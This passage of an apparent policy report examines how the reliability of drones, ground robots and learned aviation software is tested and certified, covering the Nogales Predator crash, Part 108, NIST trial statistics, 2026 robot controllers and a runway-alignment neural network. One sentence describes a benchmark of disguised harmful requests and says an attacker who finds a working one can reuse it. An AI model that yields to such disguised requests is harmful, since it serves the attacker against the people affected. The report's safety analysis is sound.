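US law generally treats an aircraft that an agency operates for a governmental function, such as patrolling a border, as a "public aircraft". The NTSB told the FAA that federal rules on crew training and licensing, aircraft certification and maintenance therefore did not apply to CBP's Predator, so CBP was "solely responsible" for overseeing its safety. A company needed an FAA airworthiness certificate to fly the same aircraft, according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007).

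The FAA still controlled access to the airspace. It authorised CBP's flights on conditions meant to protect other aircraft and people on the ground, such as carrying a transponder and avoiding populated areas. But meeting those conditions depended on the aircraft's reliability, which the FAA had not certified. When the engine stopped, the drone lost the use of its transponder and left its assigned airspace.

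To get its authorisation, CBP was supposed to certify to the FAA that the drone was airworthy. According to the NTSB, CBP could not, and the FAA temporarily waived the requirement because of national security and past experience with similar drones. CBP set up the office that ran the drone on 1 October 2005 and began flying missions three days later.

An agency can certify its own aircraft rigorously if it has engineers who are independent of the people flying the missions. CBP lacked the staff and the process to do this. The NTSB found that the people overseeing maintenance lacked engineering and maintenance expertise, and that CBP had not required General Atomics to fully assess the aircraft's safety. CBP therefore relied for much of the safety judgment on General Atomics, the contractor that had built the drone, maintained it and employed its pilots.

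In 2006 the FAA had no ordinary way to certify a drone like the Predator, although a conventional safety assessment, which traces the consequences of each failure, might well have caught the problem with the lever. Two years later, participants at an NTSB forum said that drones could still enter the national airspace only with a special authorisation or an experimental certificate, because nobody had a certified way for them to detect and avoid other traffic. None of the NTSB's 22 recommendations would have ended the public-aircraft exemption. The NTSB instead asked CBP to bring in aviation experts and write a safety plan covering the whole life of the program. These steps would have improved CBP's judgment, but CBP would still have certified its own aircraft.

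The NTSB also asked the FAA to require every drone operator to report safety-related malfunctions within 30 days, and to evaluate those reports itself. At the time of the crash, the FAA had not required CBP to report the lockups. It had begun to require such reports by late 2007, but the NTSB worried that the FAA would not analyse those from public aircraft. Without consistent reports of both failures and flying hours, nobody can calculate a reliable accident rate for federal drones or tell whether it is improving.

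### The rule for flights beyond the operator's sight

The FAA has since proposed a general rule, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the rule would apply to drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet, so it would not have covered the Nogales Predator. But it deals with several of the same problems.

The FAA's Part 108 rule was not final in early December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House had been reviewing the final version since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. Until the rule takes effect, operators generally need individual waivers. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) reports more than 1,000 of these by December 2025.

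Under the August 2025 proposal, these drones would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers would test them against standards agreed by industry, and the FAA would decide whether to accept the result. This process is less demanding than conventional certification, but it gives the FAA, as an outside body, more say than it had over CBP's Predator. Operators would need procedures for lost communications and would have to report each drone's flying hours and any loss of control or communication. These reports would provide most of the data needed to calculate an accident rate.

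The proposal's main safeguard against collisions is a requirement that drones automatically give way to aircraft that broadcast their position, usually through a system called ADS-B. According to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a piloted aircraft that was not broadcasting would usually have to give way to the drone, with exceptions around airports and over the most densely populated areas. Drones would have to detect aircraft that are not broadcasting only in the busiest controlled airspace and over those dense areas.

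More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed right of way, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on the question for two weeks. The dispute is largely about who should pay for avoiding collisions. Some commenters want every low-flying aircraft to broadcast its position, while others say that sensors for finding silent aircraft are too expensive and unproven. The pilots' association AOPA (2025) wants all drones flying beyond their operators' sight to be able to detect other aircraft, and opposes giving them a blanket right of way over aircraft that don't broadcast. AOPA has the better safety argument. GAO notes that gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters may legally fly without ADS-B, and their pilots would have to spot a small drone to give way to it. Broadcasting equipment can also fail, as the Predator's transponder did when controllers most needed it.

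The proposal sets no fixed number of drones per person. The FAA would decide case by case whether to allow plans to fly several at once. For larger or riskier operations, a "flight coordinator" would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. The coordinator would not need a pilot's certificate. Autonomy Global (2025), a trade publication, reports that companies could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than one person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions.

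According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), drone operators objected that coordinators would give only high-level commands and could not fly the aircraft by hand. An interface limited to such commands would remove the kind of lever that caused the Nogales crash. But the automation would then have to handle an engine failure by itself, and the Predator's automation could not reopen the fuel valve.

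The emergency half of the workload test is harder to meet. At Nogales, four people were in the control station when the first console froze, with only one aircraft to look after, and they failed to recognise that its engine had stopped. If a console controlling ten drones froze, all ten would need attention at once, like the missiles in a salvo against a Patriot battery. A company asking to fly ten drones from one console should first have to show what all ten would do if it froze.

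## Ground robots for bombs, rubble and nuclear waste: measuring reliability by trials

Most robots that US teams send to suspected bombs, collapsed buildings or radioactive rooms are remotely operated, and most of their tasks are short. A bomb squad can drive its robot up a staircase thirty times in an afternoon and count the failures, whereas an air defence crew cannot repeat a real engagement. Repeated trials therefore work better for ground robots than for most other federal machines, but the raw scores make the trials look more conclusive than they are.

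### The NIST test methods

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, develops tests for these robots with ASTM International, a standards organisation. NIST describes a standard test method as an agreed way to measure one capability, so buyers can compare results from different sites and dates. Users, developers and test administrators have an equal say in each method.

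Each test method uses an apparatus, which NIST wants to be inexpensive, easy to build in any country and adjustable in difficulty. One is a floor of crossing ramps that tilt the robot forwards and sideways. ASTM specifies it in three sizes because a robot that searches cramped rooms has less space to manoeuvre than one that works outdoors. In a driving test, the robot straddles a 24-metre line, rounds an obstacle near each end and returns to the line, for up to 30 laps. The tester marks each lap as a success or a fault. For dexterity tests, NIST asks for nine repetitions of tasks such as removing an object and placing it elsewhere.

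In the slide presentation *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots*, NIST tells testers to put the operator out of sight and hearing of the robot, as at a real bomb. They also keep the robot's configuration the same for the whole set of tests. Otherwise a manufacturer could fit a long, heavy arm for the reaching tests and remove it before the stairs. Expert operators drive the robot to find the best it can achieve, and a bomb squad can then compare its own operators' scores with the experts' scores on the same robot. A published score therefore reflects the expert's skill as well as the robot's abilities, and an ordinary crew will probably do worse. Messina, Huang and colleagues' *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, is a handbook on using the tests.

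Under NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* (2021), a robot demonstrates 80 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence if it completes 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with one fault, or 30 with three. Reliability is the chance of completing a single repetition. Eighty percent confidence means that a robot that falls short of the required reliability has at most a 20 percent chance of passing.

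The rule gives almost exactly 80 percent confidence when all three chances to pass are counted. A tester who sees a fault in the first ten repetitions may carry on to 20, and then to 30, so a robot that succeeds 80 percent of the time passes the test 19.5 percent of the time. Each stage looks stricter than necessary on its own. The same robot has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent, chance of ten clean repetitions, which corresponds to 89 percent confidence, and the equivalent confidence figures for 20 and 30 repetitions are 93 and 88 percent. If a tester kept adding repetitions until the results looked good, confidence would fall below 80 percent.

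Eighty percent is also a modest standard. A bomb robot might have to cross a car park, climb a staircase, open a door, place a tool and drive back. If it has an 80 percent chance of completing each step, and the steps are independent, it completes the mission 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). Separate tests can also miss problems that appear only when tasks overlap, such as reaching for an object while the robot is tilted. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022) therefore combines the tests once a robot has done each one repeatedly, for example by setting dexterity tasks on ramps.

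### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose an agency wants to show that a robot's reliability is at least R, with confidence C, and will accept no failures. If the true reliability is exactly R and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. A worse robot has a smaller chance. The agency wants this chance of a lucky pass to be no more than 1 − C:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of trials:

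n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

For 99 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence, n is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.1. The agency needs 299 trials without a failure.

| Reliability to show | Failure-free trials at 80% confidence | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 14 |
| 90% | 16 | 29 |
| 95% | 32 | 59 |
| 99% | 161 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1,609 | 2,995 |

Demonstrating a failure rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials, while raising the confidence level adds comparatively few. If the agency allows one failure, it needs 473 trials instead of 299 to claim 99 percent reliability, and it has to decide to allow that failure before testing starts.

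Good robots also often fail a zero-failure test. A robot with a true reliability of exactly 99 percent has only a 5 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, and even a 99.9 percent reliable robot fails the test about one time in four. A manufacturer who wants to be confident of passing has to build a robot far more reliable than the contract requires.

The formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that one trial does not affect the next. A motor that overheats after forty minutes breaks this assumption. Thirty trials of five minutes each, with a rest after each one, would not expose the fault, but a real hour-long search would.

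### Breakdowns in the field

For a machine that runs for hours at a time, engineers usually count failures per hour. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 1 − C gives the failure-free running time that a claim requires:

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

For 95 percent confidence, the test must last about three times the average time between failures that the agency wants to show, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. To show an average of 20 hours, a robot has to run for about 60 hours without breaking down.

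Early field robots often could not have passed such a test. *Reliability Analysis of Mobile Robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) followed 13 robots over two years. The robots averaged eight hours between failures and were available less than half the time. *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005), by the same researchers, combined ten studies of 15 models of ground vehicle, including robots at the World Trade Center in 2001 and Army field tests. The average time between failures was 6 to 20 hours. At those rates, a robot has a 72 to 90 percent chance of completing a two-hour mission without a failure.

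The causes of failure varied widely between studies. Effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on objects, caused half the failures in one study, and the control system caused 54 percent in another. Carlson and Murphy also found robots designed for too narrow a range of conditions, and radio links too weak to carry the video operators needed. A test on a smooth floor with a strong signal would not have revealed either problem.

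These figures are old, and a modern robot may do much better, but later trials of harder tasks also produced many failures. In 2015 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the finals of a contest for disaster-response robots. Each robot had to complete a course of eight tasks, including opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Three of the 23 teams finished all eight. Each team could count the better of two runs, which overstates reliability in a real emergency, where a robot may not get a second attempt. A robot with a 30 percent chance of finishing a run has a 51 percent chance of finishing at least one of two.

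Breakdowns are more serious in nuclear work. At Japan's wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant, a robot got stuck inside one reactor's containment vessel in 2015, and another got stuck in a second reactor in 2017. The operator abandoned both because nobody could go in to fetch them. These two losses don't give a failure rate without a count of missions or hours, but they do show that an average time between failures doesn't reflect how serious each failure is. A breakdown in a workshop counts the same as one in the only passage to the melted fuel. For cleanup at Department of Energy sites, an agency should also test whether its crew can pull out a disabled robot.

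### One failure in a billion hours

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a machine meets aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. Running day and night, one machine would need about 342,000 years and ten thousand machines would need 34 years, by which time the software would be obsolete.

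Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected two apparent ways around it. The first is to record the time between failures as engineers fix faults, and extrapolate the improvement. A billion-hour claim would then depend on the trend continuing far beyond anything the engineers have observed. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. However, programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and showing that the versions fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as the original claim.

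One reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Engineers know how the program works, how earlier versions behaved and what reviewers found, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed how little the tests contribute at the extreme. Suppose a system has run for T hours without failure and, before the test, every failure rate seemed equally plausible. The updated probability density for λ is then Te^(−λT). Averaging the chance of surviving another T hours over that density gives

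∫ Te^(−λT) · e^(−λT) dλ = 1/2

A thousand hours without failure give even odds of another thousand, far short of a billion. To support the billion-hour claim after a feasible test, engineers must have had nearly all of their confidence before the test began. Prior evidence helps much more with ordinary targets. If a robot's previous version passed 200 clean trials and the new version is certainly no worse, the agency needs only 99 more to reach 299. That condition is hard to justify after someone has retrained a neural network.

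Accelerated testing works well for parts that wear out. If a camera can absorb 1,000 grays of radiation before it fails, engineers can deliver that dose in ten hours instead of a hundred, provided that the faster dose does the same kind of damage. Software does not wear out, so engineers accelerate its testing by concentrating trials on difficult scenes. If one scene in a thousand in service is difficult, and those scenes cause every failure, one trial in a difficult scene reveals as many failures on average as a thousand trials in scenes sampled at random from service. This requires engineers to know which scenes are difficult, and a learned component often fails in scenes that look easy to people.

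Simulation can supply the hours. Ten thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would simulate three billion hours in under two weeks. But suppose a robot slips on wet dust once every million hours, and the simulator doesn't model wet dust. The simulation will show no failures, even though the true failure rate is a thousand times the target. Relying on simulation therefore requires real-world evidence that the simulator is accurate.

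Butler and Finelli's argument is sound for testing alone, and none of the replies overturns it. But ground robots rarely need such a low failure rate for ordinary breakdowns. A bomb robot that stalls on the stairs, for example, wastes time. A robot arm that swings while a technician is loading it can kill, and an interlock that cuts power to the motor when someone is within reach protects the technician better than billions of hours of trials. Agencies can measure mission reliability through repeated trials and use engineering to control the few failures that could kill someone.

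### Learned controllers in 2026

Until recently, a learned component in a ground robot usually did one job, such as recognising objects. Developers now also use large neural networks to control a robot's whole body. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and directly produces movements. Some developers connect a general-purpose language model to a robot and let the model write the code that controls it.

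Google DeepMind released its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model in November 2026 (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96 percent of the time. Google did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

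Without the number of trials, readers can't tell how precise the 96 percent success rate is. If it came from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 80 percent to over 99 percent. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, it would run from about 95 to 97 percent. Even at a well-established 96 percent, a robot that handled one bracket a minute would fail more than twice an hour on average. That might be acceptable in a factory where a worker can pick up dropped brackets, but not for a robot handling detonators.

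The testing firm Artificial Analysis published more of its method. Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models controlling a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each time from a fresh copy of those files. Resetting the files resembles NIST's rule on freezing the robot, but it freezes what the controller has learned.

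OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes. The 95 percent interval, roughly 51 to 70 percent, applies only to further episodes of the same ten tasks. Astra succeeded in every episode of three tasks (playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor) but in only 31 of the 70 episodes of the other seven. Even the perfect scores are weak evidence, because ten successes in ten episodes show only that reliability is at least 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

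Tests on real robots show the same unevenness. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Google's model succeeded 93 percent of the time at closing a toolbox, 75 percent at taking down a hanging mug and 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. That model's predecessor scored zero on the toolbox and the sweeping.

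Robot controllers are improving so fast that test results go out of date quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that ranks robot controllers, tracks five sets of benchmark tasks. The share of tasks that the best controller completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. On a test of 16 two-armed tasks by the robotics company XDOF, Astra's average success rate rose from 19.6 to 41.2 percent in two months, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The new model unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts. Those failures were good evidence about the earlier models, but they could not be used to predict how the next one would perform.

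XDOF's procedure suggests that repeating the tests can be practical. It runs six workstations in parallel, repeats each task 30 times and completes 480 real trials in a day, with people marking failed grasps and collisions. At that pace, an agency could run the 299 trials needed to claim 99 percent reliability in less than a day, and the 2,995 for 99.9 percent in about a week. It could repeat them after every update for a short task on a bench, but not for an hour-long search of a ruined building.

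### Why results do not carry from one setting to another

A success rate is an average over the conditions in the trial. If condition k makes up a share wₖ of the work and the robot succeeds at rate Rₖ in it, overall reliability is

R = Σ wₖRₖ

Changing the shares changes R even if the robot stays the same. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot running Google's July 2026 model succeeded at picking things up 76.3 percent of the time from a shelf, 68.4 percent from a table and 45.7 percent from the floor. In a warehouse trial with 80 percent shelf picks and 20 percent table picks, it would score about 75 percent. In a collapsed building, where nearly everything is on the floor, it would score about 46 percent at best. Small differences in the task matter just as much. With a different pair of hands, the robot unscrewed a light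 bulb 92 percent of the time but screwed one in only 36 percent.

An agency can correct for a different mix if it has measured every Rₖ, but not for a condition missing from the trials, such as smoke, standing water or a floor that gives way. More trials in the old setting only narrow the interval around the wrong average.

This is also a weakness of using the NIST tests alone on a learned controller. Thirty laps of the same course are a good way to find a loose track or an overheating motor, but they may test a neural network on little more than one visual scene. If the network misreads the floor in low sunlight, it will still pass every lap run at noon. Artificial Analysis's changing rooms and lighting are a better test for this kind of failure, while NIST's fixed apparatus makes robots easier to compare, so a buyer needs both kinds of test.

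Results can sometimes transfer well. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports that the chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the robot in the Mercedes trial, saw only a small drop in performance on the real production line after several weeks of further training. The claim comes from the manufacturer and gives no figure, but it is plausible because a factory can keep its brackets, bins and lighting almost constant, which rescuers cannot do with rubble.

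Trial results also depend on the robot's body. Artificial Analysis simulated the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. In July 2026 the US government banned new foreign humanoid and four-legged robots, and Semafor's *Robots get closer to handling unpredictability* notes that many American researchers train and test on Chinese hardware. A federal buyer who puts the same controller into an American robot with different joints, hands and weight will need new trials.

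Safety scores also apply only to the system tested. Alongside its robot model, Google released a test of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of them, but that the result does not apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5. The formulas above cannot treat this percentage as a reliability, because they assume that situations arrive at random, while an attacker who finds one request that works can use it every time.

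GAO's *On the Horizon* (2026) examines general-purpose robots, which could do many tasks in many places, and their possible use in disaster response and infrastructure repair. It says testing them in every environment where they might operate is impractical, and warns that robots built on large AI models may misperceive their surroundings or plan badly.

GAO's options for policymakers include a system that records data from every component, so that supervisors can see why a robot acted as it did and shut it down sooner. These records would also provide the data on failures and operating hours needed to calculate field reliability. Another option is a software layer that makes the robot wait for a person to confirm each step of a plan. That suits a pipeline repair, where the robot can usually wait. But GAO also points out that during a disaster, people may be unable to supervise robots and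 normal communications may be down. A robot that needs approval for each step would then stop mid-job.

Whether stopping is safe depends on the machine and what it is doing. A tracked bomb robot that loses power stays where it is, but a walking humanoid may fall over. GAO gives the example of a robot that loses power while holding something heavy above people, and suggests that a robot should never hold a large object in a position from which a power failure would drop it. Researchers told GAO that current work concentrates more on performance than on failing safely. The success rates published for the 2026 models have the same emphasis, since a dropped bracket would count as a failure whether it hit the floor or a person. An agency running its own 299 trials should therefore record how each failure ended, and cut the power on purpose in some of them.

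## A neural network that aligns an aircraft with the runway: aviation certification applied to learned software

Testing alone cannot show that software fails less than once in a billion flight hours, so civil aviation also relies heavily on how engineers specify, write and check each program. The rules for doing so assume that people write the program line by line. In July 2026 the FAA published a study in which GE engineers tried to adapt this approach to a neural network that helps keep an aircraft on the runway centreline after landing.

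### How the severity of a failure sets the amount of checking

Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment. For each function of an aircraft system, they work out what would happen if it stopped or gave wrong results without warning. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. The FAA applied this principle in its original circular on the subject. The current version, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers how to calculate a failure's average probability per flight hour.

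| Worst effect of the failure | Probability limit per flight hour | Design assurance level | Software objectives at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | E | 0 |

The International Federation of Airworthiness cites the same limits for catastrophic and minor failures in European rules for vertical take-off aircraft.

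The one-in-a-billion limit comes from accident records. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and faults in aircraft systems accounted for roughly a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that a large aircraft has about a hundred possible failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

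Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from how long similar pumps have lasted, but they cannot do this for a new program, because a programming mistake causes the same failure every time the triggering conditions arise. They therefore decide how carefully to work based on how severe the effects of a failure would be. Under ARP4754, SAE International's guideline for developing aircraft systems, they give each function a design assurance level from A to E. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, lists the objectives that developers must meet at each level. Meeting all 71 objectives does not prove a failure rate of one in a billion, but regulators accept it as good reason to believe that dangerous mistakes are very unlikely.

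Most of these objectives concern verification by reviews, analyses and tests, and much of that work depends on tracing requirements, code and tests to one another. For example, to warn a crew about to land with the wheels up, engineers might write a high-level requirement that a horn sound below 500 feet if the landing gear is up. They expand it into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, then write the code. At levels A to C, they must be able to trace each piece of code to a requirement, and each requirement to code and a test.

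They also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If a line never runs, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also take every decision both ways. At level A they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the horn, that takes three tests: low with the gear up (horn), low with the gear down (silence), and high with the gear up (silence). At level D, developers don't have to write low-level requirements or measure coverage.

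### Where the method breaks down

Parts of this method still work for a neural network. Engineers can assess the effect of a wrong steering command without knowing how the software produced it. They can also write a high-level requirement, such as that the software must estimate the aircraft's angle to the centreline to within one degree.

But nobody can break that requirement down into instructions for individual weights, so there are no low-level requirements in the usual sense and nothing to trace. Coverage also becomes uninformative. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every neuron helps process every input to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage. The test image would not need to show a runway.

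Ordinary tests also support weaker conclusions about a neural network than about conventional software. An engineer who tests the horn at 499 and 501 feet can read the code and see that it treats all lower altitudes alike. A network may give quite different answers for two photographs that look alike to a person, so a correct answer on one is limited evidence about the other.

Developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small aircraft computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, point out that this conversion can slightly change the network's outputs, so developers must test the installed version as well as the trained one.

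Level D avoids most of these difficulties because it does not require the steps that fail for neural networks. This helps explain why Collins was able to agree on a certification method with the FAA for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. A bad recommendation has minor consequences, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of its training data, and test results. The network replaced a conventional algorithm that needed more computing power, so engineers could in principle compare the two on any number of inputs. They could not do the same for a network that reads runway photographs, because no conventional algorithm gives the right answer for those.

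### The runway-alignment network

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) analyses a hypothetical system that could help land an aircraft if its pilots were incapacitated, as they were on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. The system steers the aircraft after touchdown. A camera photographs the runway, and a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is to one side of the centreline (d, in metres) and the angle between its nose and the centreline (θ, in degrees). The flight management system calculates a correction from these estimates, and the autopilot carries it out.

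The network is tiny by current standards. A separate group of researchers built it and kept it simple because they wanted to analyse it with a mathematical proof tool. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted each picture to greyscale, divided it into 128 boxes, and kept only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each box. The network passes these 128 numbers through layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons to produce d and θ. It has about 2,300 adjustable numbers, which would fit on several printed pages, but an engineer could not find the part that recognises a centreline by reading them.

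The training pictures came from a flight simulator in which a Cessna Caravan moved along one runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. The creators trained four networks, each on pictures from a different lighting condition, and a fifth on all 179,327 training pictures. The table shows each network's average squared error on test pictures, with d and θ combined into one score.

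| Trained on | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The morning network did about 45 times worse at night than in the morning. Paul and colleagues chose the network trained on all four conditions, which did best at night, but its error at night was still four to six times its error in daylight.

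The scores are averages, so they are of little help in judging safety. If all the error were in position, a network with a score of 3 could be wrong by 1.7 metres every time, or it could be perfect on 99 pictures and wrong by 17 metres on the hundredth, which might put the aircraft on the grass. A safety case needs evidence of how often large errors occur and whether they persist from one picture to the next.

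### Hazards and the three cameras

Paul and colleagues assumed level A for their research. They rated both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic, even in the version where a person can override the autopilot. This is sensible because a pilot would have to notice and react quickly. An aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second and pointing two degrees off the centreline drifts sideways by about a metre every second.

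They identified two ways the network could contribute to these failures. It might give a wrong answer because its training did not cover an ordinary disturbance, such as noise or a tilted picture. Or the pictures might change in character, for example after someone recalibrates a camera. An input filter is supposed to block unfamiliar pictures, so the network would then produce no answer.

The filter therefore trades one catastrophic failure for another. If it is too strict, it may reject usable pictures and leave the aircraft without steering, but if it is too lenient, the network may steer by a picture it cannot interpret. Paul and colleagues list defining an unfamiliar picture as one of their unsolved problems. Even a perfect filter would not prevent every error, because a network can be wrong about a new picture that falls well within the conditions it was trained for, and nothing inside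 the network reveals the mistake.

The proposed solution uses three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, each with its own filter and network. The flight management system compares the results and must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

This helps only to the extent that the networks fail independently. Suppose each gives a dangerously wrong answer on one landing in a thousand. If the errors are independent, at least two networks will be wrong on the same landing about three times in a million (3p², with p = 0.001). But if one error in ten has a cause that affects all three cameras, such as glare on a wet runway, the networks will all be wrong on one landing in ten thousand, over thirty times as often. Their wrong answers may also agree, in which case the system gives no warning. Networks trained on similar pictures are likely to make the same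 mistakes. A different kind of sensor would be a better check, such as a receiver for the radio beam that airliners already follow in automatic landings at suitably equipped airports.

The ten-cycle rule also does not specify how long a cycle lasts. The aircraft in the earlier example would drift about ten metres before the announcement at one picture per second, the rate in the training data, but about half a metre at twenty pictures per second. In the version without a pilot, another system has to take over the steering after the announcement. Paul and colleagues describe the three-camera design as a simple illustration and did not set out to design a complete system.

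### The assurance case

An assurance case sets out why someone should believe a safety claim, for example that the network is acceptable for use in this aircraft. The claim rests on premises that would together make it true, and each premise rests on evidence such as a test result or a signed review. The case also has to state its context, including the operating conditions and any assumptions about other equipment. A reviewer can then challenge a specific step by asking whether the evidence supports the premise, or whether the premises could all be true while the claim is false.

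Paul and colleagues built their case on the Overarching Properties, which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, defined for NASA. The FAA and NASA are considering them as an alternative way to approve software that existing standards do not suit. Instead of prescribing steps, they ask developers to show that a product has three properties:

- *Intent*: the written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want from the product.
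- *Correctness*: the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable impact.

The horn would fail the intent property if its designers had chosen too low an altitude. It would fail correctness if the code did not sound the horn as the requirement specified, and innocuity if a programmer had left in a test routine that could silence it.

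In GE's approach, only the filter and network need this kind of argument. Developers can certify the cameras, autopilot and other conventional parts under existing standards. But the aircraft must prepare its pictures the same way the testers did, or the test results may no longer apply.

To support intent, reviewers compare the requirements with what the aircraft's users and makers need, check that each requirement can be tested, and look for wrong or malicious examples in the training data. The published example shows why these checks matter, because its system requirement covers the angle to the centreline during approach and landing but not the distance from it. A network could meet this requirement while the aircraft rolled parallel to the centreline, ten metres to one side. The training pictures show an aircraft on the runway but do not cover the approach, and they come only from a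 camera on the right wing, although the design also puts cameras on the nose and left wing.

To establish correctness, developers show that they trained the network as planned, and testers in a logically separate verification effort test it on other data. This separation prevents developers from tuning the network to the test. The testers check the network after training and again once it is running on the aircraft computer or a suitable substitute. Both checks depend on test data that represent real operations, including snow, worn paint and low sun. Paul and colleagues also leave open how to check efficiently that the data do so.

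They also required the training data to include every known ordinary variation that could affect the network's answer. This is useful, but it doesn't constrain the network's output. A network trained on thousands of tilted pictures may still misread them, so developers would also need a requirement that limits its error on such pictures.

Innocuity is the hardest to show. In conventional software, coverage measurements help engineers find code that no requirement calls for, but a neural network has no identifiable parts to examine in this way. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, had earlier proposed that developers instead list every way the network could contribute to harm and show that a requirement deals with each one. If they succeed, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm. The 2023 version relied on requirements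 for the network and its filter. The runway version also allows requirements on the equipment that receives the network's answers, because the network cannot detect its own mistakes.

The argument is valid only if the list is complete. Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove for systems working in the real world, and in 2023 they called the substitute "an ad-hoc solution". Because the argument depends on listing harmful behaviour in advance, it is weak for behaviour that nobody specified, which is the behaviour innocuity is mainly meant to address.

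The study provides the structure of an assurance case without the evidence to complete it. When GE's team chose among four candidate systems, it gave no weight to whether verification evidence already existed. In its earlier case, for a level D backup battery for a flight recorder, the team left out premises about the quality and use of the training data because level D does not require the equivalent checks. A level A system would need those premises. Paul and colleagues also say they do not know how to calculate a failure probability for a network as engineers do for conventional sensors. Without that probability, nobody can compare the runway system with the one-in-a-billion limit.

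### Europe's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concentrates on how developers produce a network. Its approach, which it calls learning assurance, is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the network performs well enough and handles new or slightly altered inputs.

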